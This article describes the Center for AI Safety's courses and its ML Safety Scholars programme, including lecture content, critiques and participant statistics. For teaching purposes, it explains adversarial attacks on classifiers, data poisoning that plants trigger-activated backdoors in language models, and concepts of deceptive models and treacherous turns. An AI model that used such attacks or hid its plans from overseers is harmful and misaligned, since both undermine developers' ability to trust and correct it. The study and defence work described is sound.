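# Courses, textbook and fellowships run by the Center for AI Safety

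## AI safety teaching before 2022 and the aims of the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, pronounced "case") is a nonprofit in San Francisco that studies the dangers of artificial intelligence and tries to get more people to study them. Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded it in 2022, the year Hendrycks completed a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Hendrycks still directs it. CAIS has taught machine-learning students, academic philosophers, social scientists, lawyers and the general public through courses, a textbook and fellowships.

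AI safety aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues something its makers never intended. Most present-day AI comes from machine learning (ML), in which a program, called a model, learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Many people in the field worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Writers often use "alignment" for the whole problem of getting AI to pursue what people want, while the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) uses it for one part of that problem, reducing the hazards of models that pursue the wrong goals.

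The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has broadened its stated purpose over time. On the website for its philosophy fellowship, written when CAIS had fourteen employees and collaborators, it said it worked through technical research and "advocacy of machine learning safety in the broader research community". By November 2026, its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, described a mission of reducing "societal-scale risks" by doing research, building the field of safety researchers and advocating for safety standards.

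Teaching is part of the second of those activities, field-building, which means bringing people, skills and institutions into a research field. In *CAIS Field Building*, the Center for AI Safety says the problem is too large for any single laboratory, so it offers courses to make it easier for newcomers to enter the field, and free computing time and prizes for existing researchers. Hendrycks and a collaborator, Thomas Woodside, had made a more general version of this argument in 2022. They wrote that training people may not immediately help with any technical problem, but it can greatly change how many competent researchers are working on that problem years later.

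CAIS later commissioned cost-effectiveness models of its field-building, and the modellers valued research done a year from now at 20% less than research done today. They argued that young research areas tend to grow exponentially, so people who arrive early have an outsized influence on where the area goes. They acknowledged that others hold nearly the opposite view, that the most useful safety work has to wait for more advanced models and better concepts.

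In November 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,160,000 to the Center for AI Safety for general support, according to its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. Two more general support grants followed in 2023, of about $4.0 million and $1.9 million. The second was an exit grant.

### What a newcomer could study in early 2022

At the start of 2022, people who wanted to learn AI safety mostly had to read alone. The material was scattered across popular books, YouTube videos, research papers and many posts on web forums such as LessWrong, and a reader could spend months working out who was researching what, and why. Some university towns had reading groups, but the one in Cambridge, England, had trouble keeping people. Newcomers could not follow the paper under discussion and did not return, while experienced members kept explaining the same basics.

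Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, offered to put the readings in order, and they became the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The course was run by EA Cambridge, a local group in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them took up AI risk early. In the summer of 2021 more than 250 people applied, though the organiser had expected about 50. EA Cambridge admitted 168, who met online in groups of about five for seven weeks and did about two hours of reading before each discussion. There were 28 facilitators to lead the discussions. About 120 participants came to at least three quarters of the sessions. A third round ran from January to March 2022.

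Ngo wrote little new material for it. The programme consisted of a curated list of existing texts, roughly half on the arguments for worrying about AGI and half on proposed technical solutions, and a weekly meeting to discuss them. Relying on existing texts was probably one reason it worked. The organiser of RAISE, an earlier attempt at an AI safety course, compared the two in 2021 and concluded that RAISE had gone wrong by trying to create its own materials. CAIS would return to this more laborious approach, producing recorded lectures and programming exercises.

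### The four parts of ML safety

Hendrycks had the outline of a syllabus before CAIS existed. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out a research agenda for people already working in machine learning. Its four authors came from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI. They defined ML safety as ML research that makes the adoption of ML more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The long tail is the large set of situations that are each rare but together occur often.

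They argued, in part, for starting early. They cited a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. They used the internet as a cautionary example because its designers built an academic tool without security in mind, and decades of patches have not made up for it. They also did not expect companies to fix the problem unaided. Boeing, for example, took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep pace with its competitors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people.

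They then divided the work into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, a division that CAIS's first course kept.

**Robustness** is a system's ability to behave acceptably in unusual conditions or under attack. A self-driving car, for example, has to recognise stop signs that are tilted, half hidden or made of LEDs. It also has to ignore a stop sign that is printed on a shirt, fixed to the side of a bus or held upside down by a traffic officer. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that petabytes of driving data had not covered such cases. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (2021), AIhub's plain-language summary of their paper, illustrates deliberate attack with an image that someone has altered by a small, carefully calculated amount, causing a neural network to misclassify it with high confidence. Researchers had concentrated on such tiny changes, which Hendrycks and colleagues thought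 too narrow a focus. Someone who writes malicious software does not care whether it closely resembles a harmless program, as long as the detector lets it through.

**Monitoring** covers methods for spotting hazards in a model or its inputs. Suppose a face-recognition system controls a building's door, and an attacker has tampered with its training so that it admits anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. The system passes every ordinary test because nobody testing it wears the jewellery. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor or trojan. The attacker may not need access to the model, because ML developers collect much of their training data from the open web, and a few poisoned images uploaded to a photo-sharing site may be enough. Monitoring research looks for ways to find backdoors before anyone triggers them.

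The 2021 paper used "alignment" to mean building models that represent human values and pursue them safely. This is difficult because developers have to give a system some measurable stand-in for what they want. In a boat-racing game, an AI agent trained to score points learned to score well without finishing the race, by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. The paper compares this to the story of a governor of Delhi who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which gave people a reason to breed them.

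This example also shows that the parts depend on one another. Developers can train a second neural network to judge an agent's behaviour and reward the agent for a high score. The agent then has an incentive to find behaviour that the judge overrates, just as an attacker looks for images that a classifier mislabels. Improving the judge therefore requires progress on robustness, even though the failure looks like an alignment problem.

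**Systemic safety** deals with the setting in which people build and use AI. An ML system runs on ordinary software, and an intruder who finds a hole in that software could take control of the system without touching the model. Systemic safety research would include using ML to find and patch insecure code, and building ML tools that help institutions forecast events and make better decisions. The paper describes policy and governance as integral to safe deployment but mostly leaves them aside, because most of its expected readers were technical ML researchers. Systemic safety is the most open-ended of the four parts, and the paper acknowledges that its treatment of it is incomplete.

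### Pragmatic AI Safety

The paper discussed accidents, attackers and bad incentives at length but contained little about extinction. Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in *Open problems in AI X-Risk [PAIS #5]*, explained that this was deliberate, because the paper was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. Their post, dated 10 June 2022, covered many of the same research areas and was open about existential risk as the motive. It was the fifth in a series called Pragmatic AI Safety, which Woodside, a Yale undergraduate on leave, wrote with Hendrycks for readers of AI safety forums.

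Honesty in language models is an example of how much the framing changed, though a researcher might run much the same experiment under either framing. In 2021 honesty came under monitoring, and the reason for studying it was that people who oversee a model need an accurate impression of what it knows. The 2022 post put it under alignment. Woodside and Hendrycks worried about a "treacherous turn", in which a model deceives people about its plans until they can no longer stop it, and a reliable test for dishonesty could expose the plan before then.

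Woodside and Hendrycks also changed the definitions. Alignment was now about hazards that come from the model itself, and robustness was about vulnerability to hazards from elsewhere. CAIS soon described monitoring as a way to reduce exposure to hazards. Safety engineers commonly break a risk down into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, so the scheme had moved from a list of promising ML topics towards general risk analysis.

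The series began by criticising existing AI safety research. Woodside and Hendrycks judged that older research, which was mathematical and concerned hypothetical future systems, had made little progress. They wrote that safety teams at AI companies ran real experiments but often made models more capable at the same time, and that neither group paid serious attention to the people and organisations around the technology. They offered an alternative based on three principles, which they meant to complement existing approaches.

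The first was to work as ML researchers already do, by breaking a distant goal into small empirical problems, measuring progress on them objectively, and persuading anonymous reviewers that the result matters. The second was to avoid what they called capabilities externalities, meaning advances in general AI capabilities that are a by-product of safety work. For instance, training a model to understand the world better may prevent some accidents, but it also makes the model more capable. They wanted researchers to show by measurement that a safety method did not advance general capabilities. They therefore preferred research on honesty (a model asserts only what it holds to be true) to research on truthfulness (what it asserts is in fact true), because making a model more truthful usually involves making it more knowledgeable.

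Their third principle was to treat AI as a sociotechnical system, considering the technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. They drew on Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has advised several high-risk industries and regards safety culture as the most important thing to fix to prevent accidents. ML had little safety culture. Woodside and Hendrycks wrote that many researchers rolled their eyes at the mention of safety or alignment, and that lecturing them about superintelligence was liable to backfire. Interesting, well-defined problems that researchers could start on immediately seemed a better way to interest them. The first CAIS course can be read as an attempt to supply such problems.

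The authors argued that the field should spread its effort over many research directions, as investors spread their money. One commenter objected that investors diversify to reduce variance and accept a lower expected return, whereas people trying to prevent a catastrophe should care only about how much they reduce its probability. The commenter still thought a varied portfolio was probably right, because it yields information about which directions work. That is a better argument for a broad syllabus, because students who have seen several research areas can at least find out which ones they are good at.

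### Three gaps, and the programmes that followed

CAIS made its first course public in August 2022. Woodside, Hendrycks and Zhang wrote *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* under their forum names, TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z (2022). They called AGI Safety Fundamentals the best conceptual overview available and named three things that were missing.

No course introduced students to empirical safety research, which involves training and testing real models. Some participants in the 2021 Cambridge programme had described the readings as "philosophical" or abstract and asked for more about current ML.

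There was also no course in the usual university form, with lectures, readings and assignments. The authors cared about this because a professor could more easily adopt a course already in that form.

The last gap was that most existing materials assumed a reader unusually open to the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, and the authors did not think they could assume this of ML researchers. EA Cambridge's recruitment partly supports their view, since it advertised through AI safety mailing lists and effective altruism groups, where people were likely to have met the idea already.

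CAIS's teaching since then has run as follows:

- **Summer 2022:** students in ML Safety Scholars, a summer programme, try out the technical course.
- **August 2022:** CAIS releases the course, Introduction to ML Safety, free online.
- **2023:** CAIS runs two online cohorts of the technical course and hosts a dozen academic philosophers for seven months, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023) records.
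- **July 2024:** the first online course based on CAIS's general textbook begins.
- **December 2024:** Taylor & Francis publishes the textbook, Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which is also free to read online.
- **2026:** CAIS adds the AI and Society Fellowship, a three-month research programme for economists, lawyers and scholars of international relations, and a short public course with the online-learning company Coursera.

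## What the Intro to ML Safety course taught

Hendrycks spent about eight months preparing the course that CAIS released in August 2022. It combined recorded lectures with readings, written questions and programming exercises. In their announcement, TW123 and colleagues (Woodside, Hendrycks and Zhang) listed 23 lectures in seven sections, of which two were still to come:

| Section | Lectures | Assignments |
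|---|---|---|
| Background | Introduction; deep learning review | Written, programming |
| Hazard analysis (later "safety engineering") | Risk decomposition; accident models; black swans | Written |
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness; black swan robustness | Written, programming |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection; interpretable uncertainty; transparency; trojans; detecting emergent behaviour | Written, two programming |
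| Alignment | Honest models; power aversion (forthcoming); machine ethics | Written, programming |
| Systemic safety | ML for improved decision-making; ML for cyberdefence; cooperative AI | None listed |
| Existential risk | Overview; possible existential hazards; safety-capabilities balance; risks from human-AI coevolution (forthcoming); review and conclusion | Written reflection |

Students needed to know deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. *Skill up in ML for AI safety*, a post advertising the run that began in February 2023, also asked for multivariable differential calculus and either linear algebra or introductory statistics. It estimated the work at five hours a week for eight weeks. The *Intro to ML Safety virtual program* post raised the estimate to five to ten hours a week for the summer run. The Center for AI Safety's online course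 description, *Introduction to ML Safety*, directed people without the background to free courses from MIT, the University of Michigan and New York University.

According to *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars*, the students who tried out the course in summer 2022 spent five weeks learning machine learning and deep learning, then the next three covering all the safety lectures. To practise reading research, they had to summarise many of the assigned papers and name a strength or weakness that each paper did not mention.

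After reviewing deep learning, the course spent three lectures on how safety engineers in other industries analyse risks, accidents and rare extreme events. It then moved on to the technical sections.

The forum user zeshen, an oil and gas engineer taking part in Refine, a programme for new alignment researchers, reviewed the whole course soon after its release. The reviewer had some experience in engineering safety but had never worked in ML. *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* praised the practical, systematic approach but questioned whether many of the topics related to ML safety. Woodside, who had helped make parts of the course, replied to many of the points. The criticisms concern the lectures more than the exercises, because zeshen had watched the videos but only browsed the review questions.

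### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered in order to make a model fail. To an image classifier, a picture is a long list of numbers, x, giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. In the simplest version of the problem, an attacker may change every number, but only within a budget ε:

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The left side is the largest change to any single number. Researchers often set ε at 8/255, so that no number changes by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

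Such small changes can defeat a model because their effects add up. *Lecture 18* (2022), from a Berkeley deep learning course that taught the same methods in April 2022, contains an example that a student can check by hand. A simple model multiplies each of ten inputs by a weight of +1 or −1, adds up the results, and turns the sum s into a probability, eˢ/(1 + eˢ). For one set of inputs the sum is −3, which gives a probability of about 0.05. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.5 raises those with a weight of +1 and lowers those with a weight of −1 by that amount. Each change adds 0.5 to the sum, so the ten changes raise it to 2. The probability is then about 0.88, and the model's answer flips. A photograph contains many thousands of numbers, so an attacker can get the same effect with much smaller changes to each.

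A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, so the attacker uses a gradient instead. The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on an input x whose correct label is y. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss. The attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts x to raise it. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each number in the image, whether increasing it would raise or lower the loss. The attacker moves every number by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. In the ten-input example, this produces the changes described above. Projected gradient descent, which was also on the syllabus, is a stronger attack. It takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient each time, and cuts any total change larger than ε back to ε.

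The main defence is adversarial training. For each batch of training images, the developer first attacks the current model and then updates the model to do better on the attacked images. In symbols, the developer looks for the θ that gives

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's best move, and the outer minimum is the developer's response. According to the Berkeley lecture, this was the best defence known in 2022, but it could reduce accuracy on unaltered images by 10% or more. Models also remained far weaker against kinds of attack that were not used in training.

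CAIS wanted safety research that did not advance general capabilities. One of zeshen's objections was to robustness research, because zeshen could not see how making a classifier robust differed from making it better. Woodside replied that robust models tend to be less accurate. The Berkeley figure for lost accuracy supports Woodside, at least for adversarial training.

Woodside had a weaker answer to the objection that these methods might not scale. Many of the examples were specific to image classifiers, and zeshen doubted that techniques such as training on rotated images would help align a future AGI. Woodside agreed, but thought the techniques could help people understand what general robustness would require.

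Research on language models has mostly supported the doubt. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that even the problem of small pixel changes remained largely unsolved after a decade of work, and that language models had made matters worse. Someone attacking a chatbot can type anything, so there is no natural equivalent of ε. "Harmful" output has no formal definition, so attackers have no clear loss to maximise and defenders have no clear test. Text also comes in discrete pieces, so it can't be nudged along a gradient, and people working by hand still found worse failures than automated searches did. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also warns that adversarial training may not scale efficiently to models with trillions of parameters.

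The 2022 lecture covered certified robustness, in which researchers prove that a model's output will stay the same for every input within some distance of a given one. TW123 and colleagues suggested that this work might eventually guarantee that a model would not take a treacherous turn in certain situations. That suggestion has held up especially poorly. Rando and colleagues saw little hope of defences with principled foundations for language models, because neither the attacks nor the failures have a formal definition on which to base a proof.

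I would not drop the lecture, though, and neither would the evidence.

Rando and colleagues recommend that scientific work return to small, formal problems like the pixel budget, because researchers can measure progress on them. The field's history is also still useful to students. The Berkeley lecturer noted that most proposed defences failed within weeks, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) warns that language-model research may repeat the same cycle of flawed defences and corrected evaluations.

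The other robustness lecture covered rare and extreme conditions not caused by an attacker. It seemed to zeshen that the lecture was mainly about adversarial training again, with no particularly extreme examples.

### Anomaly detection and calibration

A network trained to recognise handwritten digits will classify any input as a digit. It can assign 91% probability to its answer even when the input is random noise. An anomaly detector is meant to detect inputs unlike the training data, so that a person or a more cautious system can take over.

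The detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The basic method in the course used the classifier's own probabilities:

score(x) = 1 − (the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class)

A single probability is unreliable, as the noise example shows, but classifiers tend to give lower top probabilities to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones.

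Suppose three normal inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two anomalies score 0.5 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.4 catches both anomalies but raises one false alarm, while 0.7 removes the false alarm but misses an anomaly. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve, known as AUROC. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. The anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs in this example, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

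An operator has to choose a threshold, and a detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at that threshold. Students therefore also learned to measure the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies. In a lecture on anomaly detection, Dietterich (2021) called this the most relevant measure for AI safety. In the small example, catching both anomalies means a false alarm on one normal input in three.

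Researchers usually test anomaly detectors by treating one dataset as normal and another as anomalous. zeshen doubted that the boundary between normal and anomalous would stay clear for more general systems. Woodside replied that a detector trained on one set of outliers can also detect other kinds of anomalies. Training on outliers in this way is called outlier exposure, and *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* reports that it improved several existing detectors.

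In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found that the basic score worked less well when a classifier had many similar classes. For instance, a classifier may split its probability for an ordinary photograph of a dog among several breeds, and the low top probability makes the photograph look anomalous. They got better results on two large image collections by using the classifier's largest raw output, before its conversion into a probability. This improved the method but didn't answer zeshen's question about the boundary. Rando and colleagues point out that language models learn from nearly the whole internet, with no clean division between training and test data, which makes it hard to say what an unfamiliar input would be.

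The lecture on interpretable uncertainty was about calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. It is 90% confident in 50 of them and gets 40 right, which is 80%. It is 60% confident in the other 50 and gets 30 right, which is 60%. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the root-mean-square calibration error is

√(0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0²) ≈ 0.07

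The course also covered sharpness, which is how close forecasts are to 0% or 100%, because a well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who announces a 50% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which days will be rainy. The course also taught the Brier score, which rewards both calibration and sharpness. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. The 50% forecaster scores 0.25. A forecaster who says 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest, and is right nine times in ten, scores 0.09.

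zeshen thought calibration might simply make models more powerful by improving their forecasts. One common correction shows that it need not. Developers divide all of a classifier's raw outputs by the same positive number, called a temperature, before converting them into probabilities. This changes how confident the classifier appears but not which answer comes first, so its accuracy stays the same. The people using it get a better idea of when to overrule it.

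### Trojans and other hidden behaviour

The transparency lecture covered ways of looking inside a model, such as saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the classification. It included a warning that many such tools produce attractive pictures but explain little about how a model reaches its predictions. By mid-2023, the assigned reading had changed to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of how networks store more concepts than they have neurons.

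The next lecture was about trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants through training data. CAIS was interested in them mainly because they resemble treacherous turns, in which a model also behaves well until a particular condition arises. Researchers can also plant a trojan themselves, so they know what a detector ought to find. Students worked on trojans in one of the programming assignments.

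zeshen questioned the resemblance. In the literature on deceptive alignment, a model plays along with its developers because it has a goal that extends beyond the current round of training, understands that training is selecting for something else, and expects the threat of modification to end. It was unclear to zeshen what poisoned data had to do with any of this. Woodside replied that poisoning can plant a fixed response to one narrow situation. A treacherous turn may work in a similar way, so methods for detecting one might help with detecting the other.

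Woodside's reply justifies trojans as practice for people building detectors, but it does not show that training would produce a deceptive model without an attacker. A detector built to find a fixed trigger could miss a model whose behaviour depends on a more complicated judgement, such as whether anyone is checking its work.

Trojans matter more as a security problem now than when CAIS recorded the lecture. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. One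 hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, including the largest, where they made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Gibberish is fairly harmless, and in a related experiment further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. But Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and found that here too the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The problem is hard to study in the largest models because, as Rando and colleagues note, a rigorous test traditionally means training a model from scratch, and a single run can cost millions of dollars.

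The last monitoring lecture covered abilities that appear suddenly as models grow, and proxy gaming, in which a system exploits a flawed measure of success, as the boat-racing agent did. One suggested method was to compare a system's behaviour with a trusted system's and treat a large difference as a warning. zeshen wondered whether this would only measure how well the programmers had specified the goal. Woodside gave an example where it would be useful, in which developers might have an expensive measure, such as surveying a large group of people, and a cheap one, such as a model that predicts their answers. A detector that flagged when the two diverged, without a new survey each time, "could help a lot".

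### Honest models and machine ethics

The boundary between alignment and robustness was unclear to zeshen, who asked why a model would not be aligned if its goals carry over reliably from training to use. The review describes a simulated mouse that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. This could count as a robustness failure, because the maze was unfamiliar, or as an alignment failure, because the mouse had learned the wrong goal.

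Woodside did not reply to this point. A commenter on the review suggested that the course needed to distinguish between whether a system's abilities carry over to new conditions and whether its goals do. The mouse could still navigate, and only its goal had failed to carry over. This seems a better way to divide the problem than asking which section of the course it belongs to. CAIS added a reading on such cases after a reader of the announcement recommended a paper on goal misgeneralisation. It later renamed the alignment section "Control" on the course website.

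The lecture on honest models distinguished honesty from truthfulness, as Woodside and Hendrycks had in their forum series. On one test of common misconceptions, larger language models gave fewer true answers than smaller ones, apparently because they had become better at imitating what people write. This is a failure of truthfulness, but to show dishonesty, researchers need evidence that the model internally represents the correct answer and outputs something else. The lecture described an experiment of this kind, but zeshen could not work out how it got the model to lie. Woodside explained that the paper was still under review and not yet public.

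The machine ethics material began with an introduction to the main ethical theories. It then covered datasets that test whether a model can judge everyday moral situations, and a set of 25 text-based adventure games in which an agent can score points by behaving badly. Students also learned about the moral parliament, a proposal for acting under moral uncertainty in which delegates represent different ethical theories. The programming assignment had them use transparency tools to look for inconsistencies in language models trained to make ethical judgements.

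zeshen saw little in the datasets and games beyond complicated pattern recognition on labelled examples. The criticism fits the datasets better than the games. A model can label a situation correctly without acting on the label, but in the games researchers used a model's moral judgements to steer an agent's choices, and the agent behaved better without scoring worse.

The largest gap in this section was power aversion, the study of how to make AI systems less inclined to seek power. TW123 and colleagues postponed the lecture because there was very little empirical ML research on the subject. They had likewise left out of the course any area without an empirical ML component. In early 2023, the course *Schedule* still had only slides on power aversion, covering formal definitions of power and penalties for acquiring it. The summer students discussed power-seeking through a long essay by the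 philosopher Joe Carlsmith, but they had no recorded lecture on how to reduce it.

### Systemic safety and existential risk

The systemic safety lectures were about using ML to improve the world in which people develop AI. One covered forecasting tools for institutions, and another covered cyberdefence, including detecting intruders and malicious programs and automatically repairing insecure code. The lecture on cooperative AI introduced basic game theory, such as the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by pursuing a stag together but each can safely catch a hare alone. It also warned that AI systems that cooperate well with one another might collude at people's expense.

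zeshen asked whether ML safety meant preventing AI from pursuing the wrong goals or preventing criminals from hijacking it, and thought the course should say. Woodside answered that the problems are connected: if a responsible developer builds a powerful model and someone steals it, the thief may use it irresponsibly and cause the catastrophe that the developer was trying to avoid.

The last part of the course covered existential risk. Students heard general arguments for taking it seriously, and then a list of ways AI might cause a catastrophe, such as weapons, mass persuasion and value lock-in, where one set of values becomes permanently entrenched. Another lecture explained how to choose safety research that does not advance capabilities. By early 2023, CAIS had added *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a lecture on how competition among AI systems might favour selfish ones. In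 the final assignment, students reviewed the course and evaluated the arguments about AI safety for themselves.

They may not have had enough material to do so in 2022. zeshen had hoped for a step-by-step account of how current ML could lead to catastrophe and how the techniques in the course would prevent it, but found mostly surface-level arguments and the opinions of famous people. Woodside replied that the section was unfinished. A commenter defended the light treatment, saying that some students cared only about the technical content and that more emphasis on extinction might put them off. zeshen answered that removing the chapter might be better than including it without properly engaging with the arguments.

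## Who took the technical course, 2022 to 2023

ML Safety Scholars was the summer programme in which students first tried out the safety lectures. CAIS advertised it in May 2022 for a start on 20 June, having seen the need only a few weeks earlier, and many students had already made other summer plans. Even so, more than 450 people applied. CAIS admitted just over 100, of whom 63 graduated and 41 left.

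Woodside, who managed the programme, described it at length in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* (2022). The report is frank, is written mainly for people who might run something similar, and contains most of the public evidence about the students.

### Ten weeks of full-time study

The programme was free, remote and meant for undergraduates who knew some calculus and could program. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* (2022) described a nine-week schedule. Students would spend two weeks on machine learning and three on deep learning, both using free university courses, and then three on CAIS's own safety material. The last week was for an optional project, which eventually ran into a tenth week. Each week covered about as much as three weeks of university lectures, so CAIS told applicants to expect 30 to 40 hours of work a week.

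Students who finished received a stipend of $4,500, or $4,000 if they skipped the project. The money came from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund had granted up to $490,000 for as many as 100 students. Most graduates said they would not have taken part without the stipend, though only five said it was their main motive.

The lectures were all free online, so the programme had to offer something students could not get by studying alone. Teaching assistants graded the assignments and held 16 office hours a week, spread across time zones. Speakers such as Carlsmith and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, took questions from 15 to 20 students at a time. Students were also assigned weekly readings on the wider arguments about AI. According to *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars*, the first assignment was a documentary film, and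 CAIS added $4 to every stipend to cover the cost. The organisers warned students that the experts in the film contradicted one another, and asked them to find a claim that had become much less true since 2020.

Woodside estimated that students spent about two weeks on ML safety instead of the planned three. Students found the deep learning assignments hard, and late deadlines added to the delay. Work for week 5 was due on the first day of week 7, so students tended not to start the week 5 lectures until week 6. Woodside extended deadlines for everyone several times, cancelled one assignment, and eventually let students graduate with two assignments missing. About six students would probably not have finished in time otherwise. Woodside advised future organisers to drop the general machine learning part, which students had found less useful, and to allow more time for deep learning.

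### The graduates and their survey

The 63 graduates came from 40 universities in 14 countries, and about half were in the United States. Half of all the graduates were in the first or second year of a degree. Men made up 78% and women 19%. Nearly half of the graduates had already taken an online machine learning course, and about a quarter had used machine learning in a job.

Most participants already knew something about AI safety. Two thirds had read a book on it, 29% had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group, and 90% had had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety. CAIS had advertised on forums and through groups that such people already used, so this first trial could not show whether the course would reach the less receptive researchers CAIS had in mind.

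All 63 graduates filled in an anonymous survey, which CAIS required before paying the final stipend. To check this, CAIS had students confirm on a separate, named form that they had completed it. The programme made 44 of them think AI safety was a more important problem, by their own account, while one said less important. About 62% rated the deep learning part "very useful". Students especially liked summarising research papers, which one compared to "roleplaying as a researcher".

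This is fairly good evidence about the graduates themselves. Everyone had to answer, so the results do not over-represent people with strong views, and anonymity reduced the temptation to flatter the organisers. But Woodside also wished the programme had included more counterarguments, such as those of the AI researcher Katja Grace, and students who mostly read one side of an argument may well move towards it.

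The survey gives very little information about the 41 people who left. Among graduates, 70% came to think AI safety more important. The share of all 104 students who did could be anywhere from 42%, if none of the leavers did, to 82%, if all of them did. The number who came to think it less important could be anywhere from 1 to 42. Woodside asked leavers for feedback and found it fairly similar to everyone else's, with many wishing for a lighter workload, but published no figures.

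Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* shows how much this can matter. It estimated what share of participants in another programme, a camp that gives newcomers a chance to try research, had become safety researchers because of it. The preferred estimate was 7.9%, but it fell to 1.6% (4 of 249 people) on the cautious assumption that the camp had converted nobody who didn't answer the survey.

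### Dropouts and plagiarism

Participants who left the course could have more than one reason. Thirteen had personal, family or health problems, twelve wanted to spend their time on other things, and eight found the work harder or longer than expected. CAIS had asked applicants to confirm that they had 30 to 40 hours a week available, but many assumed this was an exaggeration. Four of those who left never submitted the first assignment or replied to messages.

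Plagiarism was a reason in eight cases. CAIS suspected 19 students of it, nearly one in five, so some of them presumably graduated. At least two seemed to have enrolled intending to copy every assignment and collect the stipend, and CAIS expelled them without paying them. Woodside had assumed that people involved in effective altruism would not plagiarise, and wrote that this had been naive. Having such a background made no significant difference. Struggling students copied more, and Woodside thought the stipend had probably increased plagiarism too.

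The rules on extensions probably contributed to both problems. Officially, students could get more time only for reasons like illness, but Woodside granted nearly every request. Students who took the rule literally had to choose between dropping out and cheating. Woodside later recommended a fixed allowance of late days that students could use without giving a reason.

The weekly discussions also went badly. CAIS had too few teaching assistants to put one in every group, so the assistants moved between online breakout rooms. Some students were in rooms where the others had turned their cameras off and nobody would talk. EA Cambridge had recruited plenty of facilitators in 2021, which looks wise by comparison.

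Women were significantly more likely than men to drop out, with an odds ratio of 5.5 (80% confidence interval 2.6 to 12). The odds are the number of people who left divided by the number who stayed. If a quarter of the men had left, for example, their odds would be 1 to 3, or 0.33. The women's odds would be 5.5 times that, or 1.83, which means about 65% of them would have left. Women would then be about 2.6 times as likely as men to leave, even though their odds were 5.5 times as high.

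The 80% interval, from 2.6 to 12, is wide because there were only about a hundred students. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an 80% interval each time, about four in five of those intervals would contain the true ratio. The interval excludes 1, which would mean no difference between men and women. Researchers more often report the wider 95% interval. On the usual assumptions, Woodside's figures would give a 95% interval of roughly 1.7 to 18, which also excludes 1. The gap was therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Woodside also had to judge each student's gender subjectively, because CAIS did not have self-reported data for every student.

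Among the women, 20% left because of personal, family or health problems and 17% because of plagiarism, compared with 9% and 5% of the men. Similar shares left because of difficulty or workload, 13% of the women and 11% of the men. Woodside regretted not following up more with students who fell behind, especially women, and suspected that offering extensions more clearly would have kept more of them.

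### The eight-week cohorts

CAIS did not repeat ML Safety Scholars. In September 2022 it announced a shorter programme, Introduction to ML Safety, which kept only the safety part and required students to know deep learning already. This removed the material that had taken time away from the safety lectures, but it also excluded the beginners for whom the summer programme had been designed.

| Run | Dates | Expected hours a week | Stipend |
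|---|---|---|---|
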